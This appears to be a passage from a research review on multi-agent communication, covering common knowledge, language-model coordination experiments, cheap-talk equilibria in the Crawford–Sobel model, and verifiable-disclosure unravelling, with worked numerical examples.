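With these payoffs, a player that maximises its expected payoff should make hot dogs only if common belief is above 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. This rule predicts all-or-nothing choices, which people did not make. Krafft and colleagues found a better fit with a model in which people try to coordinate with a probability equal to the strength of common belief. If common belief is 0.5, for example, they try half the time. The model also explains the two middle conditions, because common belief is only as strong as its weakest level and both conditions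 leave the same amount of doubt, though at different levels.

This evidence is limited. A model in which people reason through only three levels fitted nearly as well. Krafft and colleagues had few data, chose one parameter to improve the fit, and had no separate data to test the model. The participants also received their information from a story and sent no messages.

### Late messages and lost messages

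Even a channel that never loses a message can fail to create common knowledge if nobody knows exactly when messages arrive. Suppose a message takes either one or two seconds, and the receiver does not know when the sender sent it. After two seconds, the sender knows that the receiver has it. But the receiver may have only just received it and may think it took one second, so it does not yet know that the sender knows. Each further level of knowledge takes more time, so the agents never reach all of them. By this standard, people in a video call never gain common knowledge of anything said.

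Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) argue in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that the problem is the definition of common knowledge, which requires everyone to gain it at the same instant. They instead tie each agent's knowledge to an event, here sending or receiving a message. When the sender sends the message, it knows that the receiver will know the content on receiving it. When the receiver gets the message, it knows that the sender knew this, and so on. Under this definition, the content is common knowledge across the two events, even if a carrier pigeon takes eight hours to deliver the message.

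They apply this to two generals who want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. At noon one of them learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who always arrives but may take one or two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. They can still coordinate if one starts preparing when the emissary leaves and the other when the emissary arrives, because both will be ready by sundown.

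Even under the new definition, agents cannot reach common knowledge in the electronic mail game, because a message may never arrive. For agents that need common knowledge, a slow channel that always delivers in time can therefore be better than a fast one that occasionally loses a message. Many teams do not need common knowledge. In Pynadath and Tambe's helicopter experiment, mutual belief was often not worth the communication required to bring it about.

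### Public channels and shared views

Agents can avoid the long chain of confirmations if they all receive a message together and can see that everyone received it, as with the father's announcement or the loudspeaker. They can also gain common knowledge without a message, by seeing the same things.

*Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) presents MACKRL, a learning method built on this idea. Suppose each agent reliably sees everything within a certain distance and knows how far the others can see. If two agents can see each other, each can work out which objects are in the other's view, so any object in both views is common knowledge between them. If a third agent sees both of them but neither sees it, it shares no common knowledge with either.

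MACKRL chooses actions in three stages. A top-level policy divides the agents into pairs, using only what they all commonly know. For each pair, a second policy either picks a joint action based on what the two commonly know or leaves each agent to decide alone, using everything it has seen. The agents start with the same random seed, a number that determines all their "random" choices. Each member of a pair can therefore run the pair's policy separately and get the same joint action without sending a message.

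In combat tasks from the game StarCraft II, MACKRL outperformed two leading methods of the time, COMA and QMIX. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues added noise to what agents saw in a simpler game, performance fell gradually. The number of possible pairings grows quickly with the number of agents, reaching 10,395 for 11 agents, but limiting the agents to a small, fixed set of pairings reduced performance only modestly.

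El Mir and colleagues tested what happens when language models lose a fully public channel. Four models played the stag hunt for five rounds, each announcing one word before every round. In one arrangement everyone saw every message. In a ring, each agent saw the messages of its two neighbours. In a star, one central agent saw every message and the others saw only the central agent's. The table shows how often all four hunted stag:

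| | Everyone sees everything | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents know who sees what | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Agents do not know | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Missing messages alone cannot explain the failures, because agents in the ring cooperated perfectly when they did not know they were missing any. El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents told about the limits became wary of players they could not hear. This caution is reasonable, since a single player hunting hare leaves everyone who hunts stag with nothing.

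The comparison is confounded, though, because the prompts that left out the limits also left out the number of players. Cooperation differed by 30 percentage points even when everyone saw every message and there was nothing to hide, so the wording of the prompts probably explains part of the gap in the other conditions too.

### Do messages make language models steadier?

In a repeated game, an agent is easier to coordinate with if it does not keep changing its action. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) tested whether messages make agents' actions more stable. Pairs of small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lore and Heydari described the game in six ways, for example as a business deal or a matter of international relations. In half the tests, each agent sent one sentence before every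 round.

For each combination of model and description, the researchers averaged cooperation in each round, drew a smooth curve through the ten averages and measured how far the averages strayed from it. Messages made play significantly steadier in 17 of the 24 combinations and significantly less steady in none. When the researchers removed random sampling from the models' choices, messages made play steadier in 11 combinations and less steady in two, both of which used a description of the game as a social interaction.

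In networks of 50 agents, full-sentence messages either made play steadier or had no clear effect. One-word messages made play slightly less steady for two of the models in some networks. A single word may be enough to name an action in a stag hunt but too vague when an agent must deal with many neighbours at once.

Lorè and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with the same four models and four games, including the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Across 19,161 pairs of agents, messages reduced the average rate of switching between actions from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. The average hides large differences between models:

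| Model | Switching in all four games | Switching in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.4% → 11.3% | 93.3% → 10.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 91.7% → 18.2% | 80.5% → 14.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0% → 17.5% | 16.7% → 11.5% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37.0% → 28.6% | 25.1% → 24.6% |

Most of the reduction comes from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they alternated between the two actions almost every round, even in a game where one action was always better. Such play is easy to predict, so "unstable" describes it poorly, and Lorè and colleagues could not rule out a simple tendency to avoid repeating the last output. With messages, agents also cooperated more often across the games and earned between 0.40 and 1.04 more points per round.

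To test whether the content of the messages mattered, the researchers replayed recorded games, changed only the latest message and calculated how much each model would be expected to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points. Irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4 points, so the mere presence of text could produce more than half the effect. But expected switching rose by 8.2 points when the researchers presented irrelevant text as the partner's message, so Qwen did respond to what its partner appeared to say.

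The other models showed this less clearly. Falcon responded about equally to real messages and irrelevant text. The latest message did not steady Gemma or Granite, although messages had greatly steadied Granite over whole games. Granite's improvement may have come from earlier messages, its own announcements or the resulting history of play.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Lorè and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activity in Qwen that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from messages about self-interest. Removing this pattern from one layer raised switching from 6 to 70 per cent. They did not remove random patterns for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to message content. All of these results come from small models, and larger ones may respond differently.

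### When talking does not prevent deadlock

In a stag hunt, all the players need to choose the same action. Coordination is harder when identical agents need to choose different actions. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard example in computer science, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, no forks remain and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

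*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem, requiring them to act simultaneously. Without messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a deadlock or ran out of time in 90 per cent of games. The rate was 25 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 13.3 per cent for a program that acted at random. The random program had an advantage because its philosophers rarely all did the same thing.

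Letting the Gemini agents talk before each move had little effect at first:

| Rounds of messages before each move | Games that failed | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30 |
| 1 | 86.7% | 30 |
| 3 | 0% | 20 |
| 5 | 5% | 20 |

In a single round of messages, all the agents speak at the same time. If each announces that it will take the fork on its left, they all learn that their plans clash, but none can tell the others how it will change its plan. Further rounds let them settle on different roles. In games with three rounds, the agents did what they had announced 76.2 per cent of the time.

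The agents could also avoid deadlock without any messages. When Gemini agents acted in turn instead of simultaneously, none of their 30 games failed. None of 20 simultaneous games failed either when the prompt told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. This rule works as long as everyone follows it, even if no philosopher knows what the others have been told. It takes a few lines in each prompt, whereas three rounds of talk among five agents take 15 messages before every move.

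## How much will a sender with its own interests reveal?

The prey in Singh and colleagues' experiment could hide its position but could not lie about it, whereas most senders can do both. Suppose an agent must ask a scheduling program for computing time to run a job. Only the agent has information about how much time the job needs, and it is best off with slightly more than the scheduler would choose to give. Asking carries no penalty and the scheduler cannot check the request, so it is unclear whether the scheduler should rely on anything the agent tells it.

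*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the sender's and receiver's interests conflict moderately, cheap talk can convey some of what the sender knows but not all of it, and that it can convey more when their interests are closer.

### A sender that always wants a little more

In the simplest version of the model, the state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Here it is the share of a computer's capacity that the job needs. The sender sees θ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a, the share it hands over. Their losses are

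receiver's loss = (a − θ)²

sender's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The receiver wants its action to match the state, θ. The sender wants the action to exceed θ by b, an amount economists call the sender's bias. If θ is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the receiver wants an action of 0.4 and the sender wants 0.5. Both sides know b. Because the losses are squared, a receiver that is unsure of the state does best by choosing the average of the states it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.

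Suppose the sender always tells the truth and the receiver always believes it. A sender whose job needs 0.4 could then report 0.5 and get what it wants. Senders in other states have the same incentive, so reports rise by 0.1. A receiver that notices will subtract 0.1 from each report, which gives the sender a reason to add 0.2, and so on. Changing the code does not help, because a sender at 0.4 wants to send whatever message the receiver takes to mean "0.5". No code that identifies every state can therefore be an equilibrium.

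This argument depends on the sender being able to exaggerate by a small amount. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example with only four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. A sender at 0 still gains by claiming to be at 1/4, because the resulting action misses its preferred one by 1/16 instead of 3/16. With a bias of 1/16, the action would miss by 3/16 after the same lie but only 1/16 after the truth, so the sender would do better to be honest. Lying by one step helps the sender only if the bias is more than half the gap between states.

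### Why vague messages survive

Vague messages can work where precise ones fail because they leave the sender no way to exaggerate slightly. Suppose b is 0.1 and the sender says "low" when the state θ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. A receiver that hears "low" can infer only that θ is between 0 and 0.3, so it chooses the average, 0.15. It chooses 0.65 if it hears "high".

The sender can now get only two actions, 0.15 or 0.65. At θ = 0.2 it wants 0.3, so it says "low", which misses by 0.15, rather than "high", which misses by 0.35. At θ = 0.4 it wants 0.5 and says "high". At θ = 0.3 it wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions, so it is indifferent.

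That indifference determines where the split has to be. A split at t leads to the actions t/2 and (1 + t)/2, and the sender at t is indifferent only if its preferred action, t + b, lies halfway between them:

t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, t is 0.3. A split at 0.5 would fail because a sender at 0.45 would prefer the action for "high" (0.75) to the action for "low" (0.25) and would lie to get it.

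When the receiver knows only that the state lies in an interval of length L, its average loss is L²/12. In the two-message equilibrium, its expected loss is therefore

0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 ≈ 0.031

In the babbling equilibrium the receiver always chooses 0.5 and loses 1/12, or about 0.083. Two vague words remove about 63 per cent of that loss.

The sender gains as much as the receiver when two messages replace babbling. Its expected loss is always the receiver's plus b², so it loses about 0.041 with two messages and 0.093 with babbling. If the receiver could count on full honesty, the sender would lose only 0.01. The sender would therefore gain by committing to the truth, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

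The receiver also loses by being suspicious. If it granted every request, it would lose about 0.01, a third of what it loses in equilibrium. But it could not stick to this policy without some commitment of its own, because once it knows that every request is 0.1 too high, it does better by giving 0.1 less.

### How many messages can survive

An equilibrium can have more than two messages if the bias is small enough. The sender must be indifferent at every boundary between intervals, and from this condition Wolitzky derives a rule that makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. In the example with b = 0.1, the intervals have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, which differ by 0.4. If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b. They have to fill the range from 0 to 1, and L has to be positive, so N can be no larger than the largest whole number for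 which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so only two can survive. The table gives the limit for other biases, with the receiver's expected loss when the sender uses as many messages as it can:

| Bias b | Most messages in equilibrium | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
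| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | 0.083 |

Low reports are more precise than high ones. With b = 0.05, the three intervals run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. The sender wants more than the receiver would give, so a claim to need very little goes against its interests, and the receiver can take it more literally.

The formula does not include the size of the channel. A sender with a thousand symbols and a bias of 0.1 can still convey only "low" or "high". Garrido-Merchán concludes that engineers who want more informative messages between agents with conflicting rewards should change the incentives instead of widening the channel.

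Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form for a wide class of losses, not only squared ones. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

The formula gives only the largest possible number of messages. With b = 0.05, there are also equilibria with one or two messages. Babbling is always an equilibrium, since a receiver has no reason to listen to empty messages and a sender has no reason to inform a receiver that does not listen. Before the sender learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages, but they may not reach it.

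Wolitzky describes a test that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008 for choosing among the equilibria. It rules out an equilibrium if a sender in the lowest state would gain by proving its state. With b = 0.1, a sender at 0 wants an action of 0.1. It gets 0.5 under babbling and would get 0 with proof. Babbling fails the test because 0 is closer to 0.1 than 0.5 is. The two-message equilibrium passes because it gives the sender 0.15, which is closer still.

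The limit on messages also assumes that the sender knows a single number and always wants to push the action in the same direction. In another of Wolitzky's examples, taken from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to buy either one. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The buyer would ignore a claim that both goods are excellent, but the seller does not care which good the buyer takes, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. The better of two such goods is worth 2/3 on average, so the probability of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer is better off too.

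### Negotiators that learned to babble

Early experiments with neural networks suggested that self-interested agents would not learn even this much. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own private value for each kind of item. The agents took turns until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and if they ran out of turns, neither got anything.

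The agents could have up to two channels. The proposal channel showed each agent the other's proposed division, which was binding if accepted. The second channel carried strings of arbitrary symbols, which were cheap talk. When the proposal channel was closed, agents still made proposals, but their partners had to accept or refuse them without seeing them.

Self-interested pairs gained nothing from cheap talk, earning 75 per cent of the highest possible joint reward with symbols alone and 77 per cent with no channel. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol, and the two agents tended to alternate at random in claiming all the items. When they could see each other's proposals, they learned to divide the items fairly, each keeping more of the items it valued and giving up more of the rest. With both symbols and visible proposals, they earned 87 per cent.

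Cao and colleagues also trained "prosocial" pairs, in which each agent received the sum of both agents' rewards. These pairs earned 99 per cent with symbols alone, against 95 per cent in silence. One agent learned to describe its values and the other learned to listen. A separate program could identify 81 per cent of the speaker's values from the messages and the item pool, compared with 25 per cent for the corresponding agent in self-interested pairs and 20 per cent for a baseline without the messages. With the proposal channel, prosocial pairs earned 93 per cent, slightly less than in silence, and they did better than in silence only when every game allowed the full ten turns.

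Crawford and Sobel's theory rules out full honesty when interests diverge a little, but it still allows vague messages under a moderate bias. Two negotiators who value different items can also gain by revealing which ones they want most. Cao and colleagues took the theory to rule out communication once interests diverge by a finite amount, and saw the agents' babbling as support for it. But the experiment does not show that babbling was the only equilibrium available to the agents.

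In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) tested partial conflicts of interest by having neural-network agents play a version of the biased-sender game on a circle. The sender's and receiver's preferred points could be any angle apart. The sender passed on less information as the angle grew, and almost none from about 120 degrees. At smaller angles, ordinary learning methods did produce communication. The researchers also re-examined the negotiation game and found that agents learned to communicate only if both sides stood to benefit.

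Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguished communication from manipulation, in which messages influence the receiver but work against its interests. A receiver that responds strongly to messages may therefore be harmed by them. Their agents' policies generally did not settle, and the equilibria of the game on a circle are unknown, so it is hard to tell how close the agents came to the best possible outcome.

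### Two learners in the original game

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, returned to Crawford and Sobel's game on a line, where they could compare what agents learned with known equilibria. They used six states evenly spaced from 0 to 1, six messages and eleven actions. Sender and receiver both used a simple form of Q-learning with no memory of earlier rounds. Each usually chose the option with the highest estimated reward and experimented less as training went on. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5.

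Every run converged, usually in under a million rounds, and most ended in an equilibrium. Even at the biases where agents missed an equilibrium most often, neither could have gained more than about 0.00085 on average by changing its policy alone. At intermediate biases, the sender revealed as much as in the best equilibrium or the next best. As the bias rose, the sender's advantage from the best equilibrium shrank. The agents switched to the next best when that advantage had nearly vanished, at a bias slightly below the level where the next best would have become the best.

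Self-interested agents can therefore learn useful cheap talk without a shared reward or help from a trainer. But fewer runs ended in equilibrium when Condorelli and Furlan made them stop exploring sooner.

### A learning sender and a receiver that keeps up

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a different pairing, in which only the sender learns by trial and error. Their motivating example was a rental platform that suggests nightly prices to hosts. The platform's program learns from how hosts respond, while the hosts come to understand how the program behaves.

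The baseline has 21 states, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and 21 messages. The sender uses Q-learning without the term for future rewards, because its messages do not affect which state comes next. It keeps a separate reward estimate for each combination of state and message. It mostly sends the message with the highest estimate for the current state and sometimes tries another. The receiver always knows the sender's current policy, including how often it experiments, but does not know which messages are experiments. It chooses the average state given the message.

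#### When interests agree

When the sender has no bias, babbling does not last. Suppose that by chance the sender uses message 7 slightly more often in state 0.1 than in other states. The receiver then treats message 7 as weak evidence of a low state and chooses an action a little below 0.5. This makes message 7 more rewarding in state 0.1 and less rewarding in high states, so the sender shifts its use accordingly and the message becomes a clearer signal. In Foerster and colleagues' small game, two Q-learners could stay stuck because neither yet responded to the other. Here the receiver responds immediately to even a slight pattern, so the sender can learn from the resulting differences in reward.

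Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome as the share of the babbling loss that messages remove, so babbling scores 0 and full honesty scores 1. The two-message equilibrium at b = 0.1 scores about 0.63. They prove that if the sender ends up experimenting very little, any stable outcome with 21 states and no bias scores at least 0.98. The bound gets closer to 1 as the number of states grows.

The bound comes from three restrictions on codes that can last under this kind of learning:

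- The sender uses a message only for a continuous run of states.
- It always identifies the middle state.
- Neighbouring groups of states that share a message differ in size by at most one.

The worst such code for 21 states scores 0.98. It identifies the middle state and divides the ten on either side into groups of one, two, three and four, with the largest groups at the ends.

Simulations agreed with the theorem. Scores ranged from 0.980 to 0.995 in 1,000 runs that started from babbling, and from 0.985 to 0.997 in another 1,000 that started from full honesty. None reached 1, so even a sender that began with the perfect code lost part of it.

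#### Why experimenting makes honesty harder

The sender loses the perfect code because it experiments. Suppose one message in ten is random and the rest are honest. A receiver that sees "0.1" knows that the state is 0.1 with probability 0.9, plus a 10 per cent chance that the message tells it nothing. It therefore chooses

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14

If the sender reports 0.05 instead, the receiver chooses 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095, which is much closer to the true state. A sender with exactly the same goal as the receiver can therefore gain by exaggerating how extreme the state is. But if it reports 0.05 in several states, the receiver can't tell those states apart, which is why the largest groups of states form at the ends of the range.

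By the end of the simulations, only about one message in a thousand came from deliberate random exploration, too few to create this incentive. But the sender had experimented much more at the start, and Calvano and colleagues argue that it could get stuck in a code it learned then. When they reduced its randomness very slowly, to a very low level, the sender nearly always learned to be fully honest.

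#### When interests conflict

Learning never settles once the sender's bias exceeds half the gap between states (0.025 in the baseline). Calvano and colleagues proved that learning can settle only close to an equilibrium, and that above this threshold it cannot settle near any equilibrium, including babbling and the interval equilibria that Crawford and Sobel found.

In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, every run ended in a cycle. The highest states shared one or more messages permanently. Below them, the sender's code kept changing:

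1. In each state, the sender learns to use the message of a slightly higher state, because that message brings a higher action.
2. The receiver sees the change and lowers its response to that message, so the sender moves up again.
3. The message that once meant the lowest state falls out of use, apart from occasional experiments.
4. An experiment can come from any state, so the receiver answers the abandoned message with an action near 0.5. The sender then starts using it in states near the middle, and the cycle continues.

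The sender exaggerates constantly but still reveals more than in the best equilibrium. A message is informative if the receiver can work out which state it came from, even if the message is not literally true. Suppose the sender says "0.25" when the state is 0.2 and "0.3" when it is 0.25. A receiver that knows this can recover both states exactly, so it holds no false belief and has not been deceived. In the simulations, both sides had higher average payoffs than in the best equilibrium. The sender benefits because the receiver corrects for the exaggeration. With a bias of 0.1, the sender's loss is only 0.01 when the receiver corrects for it completely, compared with 0.041 in the two-message equilibrium of the original game.

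Garrido-Merchán writes that "no architecture can exceed" the bound on the number of messages. The cycles show that this claim is too strong, because the bound limits only what agents can reveal in equilibrium, and a pair that never reaches an equilibrium can reveal more.

Experimenting also has a different effect when interests conflict. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, proved that a small amount of noise in the channel can raise welfare at almost every bias. The earlier figures suggest one reason. With one random message in ten, an honest report of 0.1 leads to an action of 0.14. A sender with a bias of 0.1 wants 0.2, so the noise leaves it with less to gain by exaggerating. But in Calvano and colleagues' simulations with a bias, the sender eventually did worse the more slowly its randomness fell. A slow reduction leads to full honesty when interests agree but lowers the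 sender's payoff when they conflict, so a designer who does not know which applies will find it hard to choose a rate.

### Would larger systems behave the same way?

Condorelli and Furlan's agents settled into equilibria, but Calvano and colleagues' agents never did when the sender was biased. Condorelli and Furlan used fewer states, let the receiver learn at the same pace as the sender, and reduced exploration towards zero. Calvano and colleagues kept a little exploration and gave the receiver full knowledge of the sender's policy. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

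The assumption that the receiver knows the sender's policy is probably the hardest to meet outside a simulation. A host who gets a price suggestion from a program sees one number, not what the program would suggest in every state. Calvano and colleagues argue that people can often tell from the outcomes that a program is experimenting and will adjust their expectations. They report similar results when the receiver learns faster than the sender, but expect worse results when the receiver lags behind. For example, if the sender has moved up one step since the receiver last learned its code, the receiver's action will be 0.05 too high. The sender would then profit from exaggerating and do more of it, and the receiver might eventually stop listening. This is a conjecture, but a program that updates every hour could easily outpace a person who checks prices once a month.

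The sender's table of estimates is a simplification too. It has 441 entries, one for each pairing of 21 states and 21 messages. The sender learns each entry separately, so it can start exaggerating in state 0.2 without changing what it does in state 0.8. A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so learning to exaggerate in one state may change what it does in others. A language model also has far too many possible messages to try them all. Calvano and colleagues chose the table because it makes the mechanism easy to follow, and they acknowledge that results may differ in other systems.

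The evidence from neural networks is mixed. Noukhovitch and colleagues' agents generally never settled and revealed less as conflict grew, similar to the tabular sender. But Cao and colleagues' self-interested agents kept babbling, whereas Calvano and colleagues' sender reliably moved beyond it. This may be because the partners of Cao and colleagues' agents were still learning and could not respond at once to a faint pattern in the messages.

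Language models also begin with a shared language, so "the job needs 0.4" has a meaning before any learning. Calvano and colleagues tried two versions of their game with a natural vocabulary. In one, the sender's payoff fell slightly when it departed from the literal meaning, and in the other, some receivers took every message literally. The patterns of communication were much the same, and the sender learned to use the natural vocabulary. The researchers plan experiments to find out whether human receivers can follow a code that keeps changing.

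## Will agents disclose facts they can prove, or stay silent?

The agent that asked a scheduler for computing time could exaggerate because the scheduler had no way to check its request. Suppose the agent could attach the log of an earlier run, which it can withhold but not alter. It would send the log if its job were demanding and would rather send nothing if the job were small, but the scheduler may infer from a missing log that the job is small.

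In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that such guesses can force every sender to disclose what it knows. Economists call this argument unravelling.

### How silence unravels

Suppose a seller has a product whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller knows the quality and has a test report that proves it. The seller can show the buyer the report for free or stay silent. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality it expects.

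If no seller showed its report, the buyer would pay the average, 0.5. A seller with a quality of 0.9 would then gain 0.4 by showing its report, and every other seller above 0.5 would also gain. Once they all show their reports, only sellers below 0.5 stay silent. Their average quality is 0.25, so the buyer now pays 0.25 for an unproven product. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 then do better by showing their reports, which lowers the price of an unproven product to 0.125, and so on until it reaches zero. In equilibrium, every seller with a quality above zero shows its report, and the buyer assumes the worst of any seller that does not.

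With cheap talk, this seller could convey nothing, because it would claim a quality of 1 whatever the true quality was. When the seller can prove the quality, the buyer learns it exactly, even though the seller always wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one.

The argument requires a buyer that pays a little more for every small improvement in its belief about quality. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example where this condition fails. The seller profits only from selling a bundle, which the buyer takes if it expects a quality of at least 0.75. Suppose every seller above 0.5 proves only that its quality is at least 0.5. Their average quality is 0.75, so they all make the sale. A seller at 0.95 gains nothing by proving more, and a seller at 0.4 cannot prove this because its quality is too low. Half of all sellers now sell the bundle, compared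 with a quarter under full disclosure. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of this game, so the theory does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

### When proof costs something

Now suppose that showing the report costs the seller 0.1. Sellers above some cutoff t show it and the rest stay silent. Silent sellers have an average quality of t/2, so the buyer pays them t/2. A seller exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way:

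t − 0.1 = t/2, which gives t = 0.2

Sellers with a quality below 0.2 stay silent and receive 0.1. A seller with a quality of 0.15, for example, would keep only 0.05 after paying 0.1 for its report. The cutoff is always twice the cost of a report, so nobody shows one if it costs 0.5 or more.

The sellers as a group would be better off if none of them could prove anything. The buyer always pays the expected quality, so the average price is 0.5 whatever the sellers disclose. But 80 per cent of sellers pay 0.1 to disclose their quality so that the buyer doesn't suspect it is low, which leaves sellers with an average of 0.42.

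A cost does not always stop the unravelling. The seller at the cutoff who shows its report gains the gap between its own quality and the average quality below it. When quality is uniform, that gap shrinks to zero as the cutoff falls, so any cost eventually exceeds it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that if very bad outcomes are common enough, the gap can stay larger than the cost however low the cutoff goes. Every seller then pays to disclose, to avoid being mistaken for one of the very bad ones. When more precise reports cost more, the amount a seller spends on its report is itself a signal, and *Persuasion with communication costs* (Hedlund, 2015) shows that full disclosure can survive in this case too.

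### When the seller may have nothing to show

Sellers can also hide if the buyer is unsure whether they have any evidence, as in a model that the economist Ronald Dye published in 1985. Reports are free again, but one seller in five has none, does not know its quality and cannot prove that it lacks a report. The average quality of these sellers is 0.5. Of the sellers with reports, those below a cutoff t stay silent too, and their average is t/2. The buyer cannot tell the two groups apart, so it pays every silent seller

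(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8t × t/2) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8t)

The seller at the cutoff would get t by showing its report, so this price must equal t. Rearranging gives

0.4t² + 0.2t − 0.1 = 0, so t ≈ 0.31

Informed sellers whose products are worth less than 0.31 therefore stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them from uninformed sellers. About 55 per cent of silent sellers are concealing a report. This lowers the price for uninformed sellers, who receive 0.31 for products worth 0.5 on average.

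If q is the share of sellers without a report, the cutoff is √q ÷ (1 + √q). Even if only one seller in a hundred has no report, the cutoff is about 0.09, and sellers below it can hide. An agent that could plausibly have lost its log, or never kept one, can therefore conceal bad results from a fully rational receiver.

Bertomeu and colleagues treat both obstacles as one by modelling a seller without evidence as a seller with an infinite disclosure cost. Combining the obstacles raises the cutoff further, to about 0.42 if one seller in five has no report and showing one costs 0.1. In their more general model, each sender's cost can vary and is known only to that sender. This helps explain why company managers often publish forecasts containing bad news, since with a single known cost, only firms with good enough news would publish.

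The buyer may also doubt whether it has seen all the evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a hedge fund that trades privately before it seeks outside investors. Investors do not know when the trading began, so the manager can cut off a run of early losses and present the rest as the full record, and investors cannot rule this out however long the record is.

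A sender that expects to have to disclose what it learns can avoid learning bad news. In the model in *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024), a sender privately decides what to investigate. If it can prove good enough news, it reveals everything it found, but it may have chosen not to learn much. The prosecutor in the earlier example similarly controlled what the judge knew by choosing the investigation.

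### Proof that helps the other side bargain

So far, proving a better quality has always brought a better price. In other negotiations, the receiver can use the proof against the sender. Suppose a buyer's value for a product is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a seller with no production costs makes a single offer. If the seller knows only this, its best price is 0.5. A buyer who values the product at 0.9 then gains 0.4. If she proved her value, the seller would charge 0.9 and she would gain nothing.

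Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) point out in *From Design to Disclosure* that unravelling fails here because no type of buyer gains by revealing everything. Revealing part of the truth can still help. A buyer with a value of 0.4 will not pay 0.5. If she proves only that her value is below 0.5, the seller's best price falls to 0.25, and both sides gain from a sale that would not otherwise have happened. Ali and colleagues find that games of this sort have a wide range of equilibria, from full disclosure to none, so the theory alone is little help in predicting how much a buyer will reveal. The prey that learned to stay silent in Singh and colleagues' experiment faced the same basic problem.

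### Opposed parties who pay to report

A decision maker might hope to learn more by listening to both sides. In *Strategic communication with reporting costs*, Emons and Fluet (2019) consider a judge who wants her decision to match the true state, a number from 0 to 1. Party A wants the decision as low as possible, and party B wants it as high as possible. Both know the state, and each can either pay to prove it or stay silent.

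If neither party reports, the judge makes a default decision. Party A reports only when the state is below the default by more than its cost of reporting, and party B only when the state is above the default by more than its own cost. With costs of 0.1 each and a default of 0.5, states between 0.4 and 0.6 stay hidden. Having an opponent helps when the obstacle is missing evidence, because every fact then has some chance of coming out. It cannot fully overcome reporting costs, because neither side gains enough from reporting states near the default.

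The judge may do better by hearing only one party. Suppose the likelihood of a state rises in a straight line from zero at 0 to a peak at 0.5, then falls in a straight line back to zero at 1. With both parties, the hidden range from 0.4 to 0.6 covers 36 per cent of cases. If the judge hears only party B, she takes its silence to mean that the state is low and sets the default at 0.2. Party B then reports everything above 0.3. The hidden range is now wider but covers only 18 per cent of cases, and the judge's average squared error falls by about a fifth.

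### Do receivers distrust silence?

Unravelling depends on the receiver drawing the right conclusion from a missing report. If a buyer always paid 0.3 for an unproven product, every seller whose product was worth less than 0.3 would stay silent, and the buyer would overpay by 0.15 on average.

In a laboratory game with human players, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* found that senders disclosed favourable facts and withheld less favourable ones. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, but receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, describe the same pattern across earlier experiments that each concerned a single fact.

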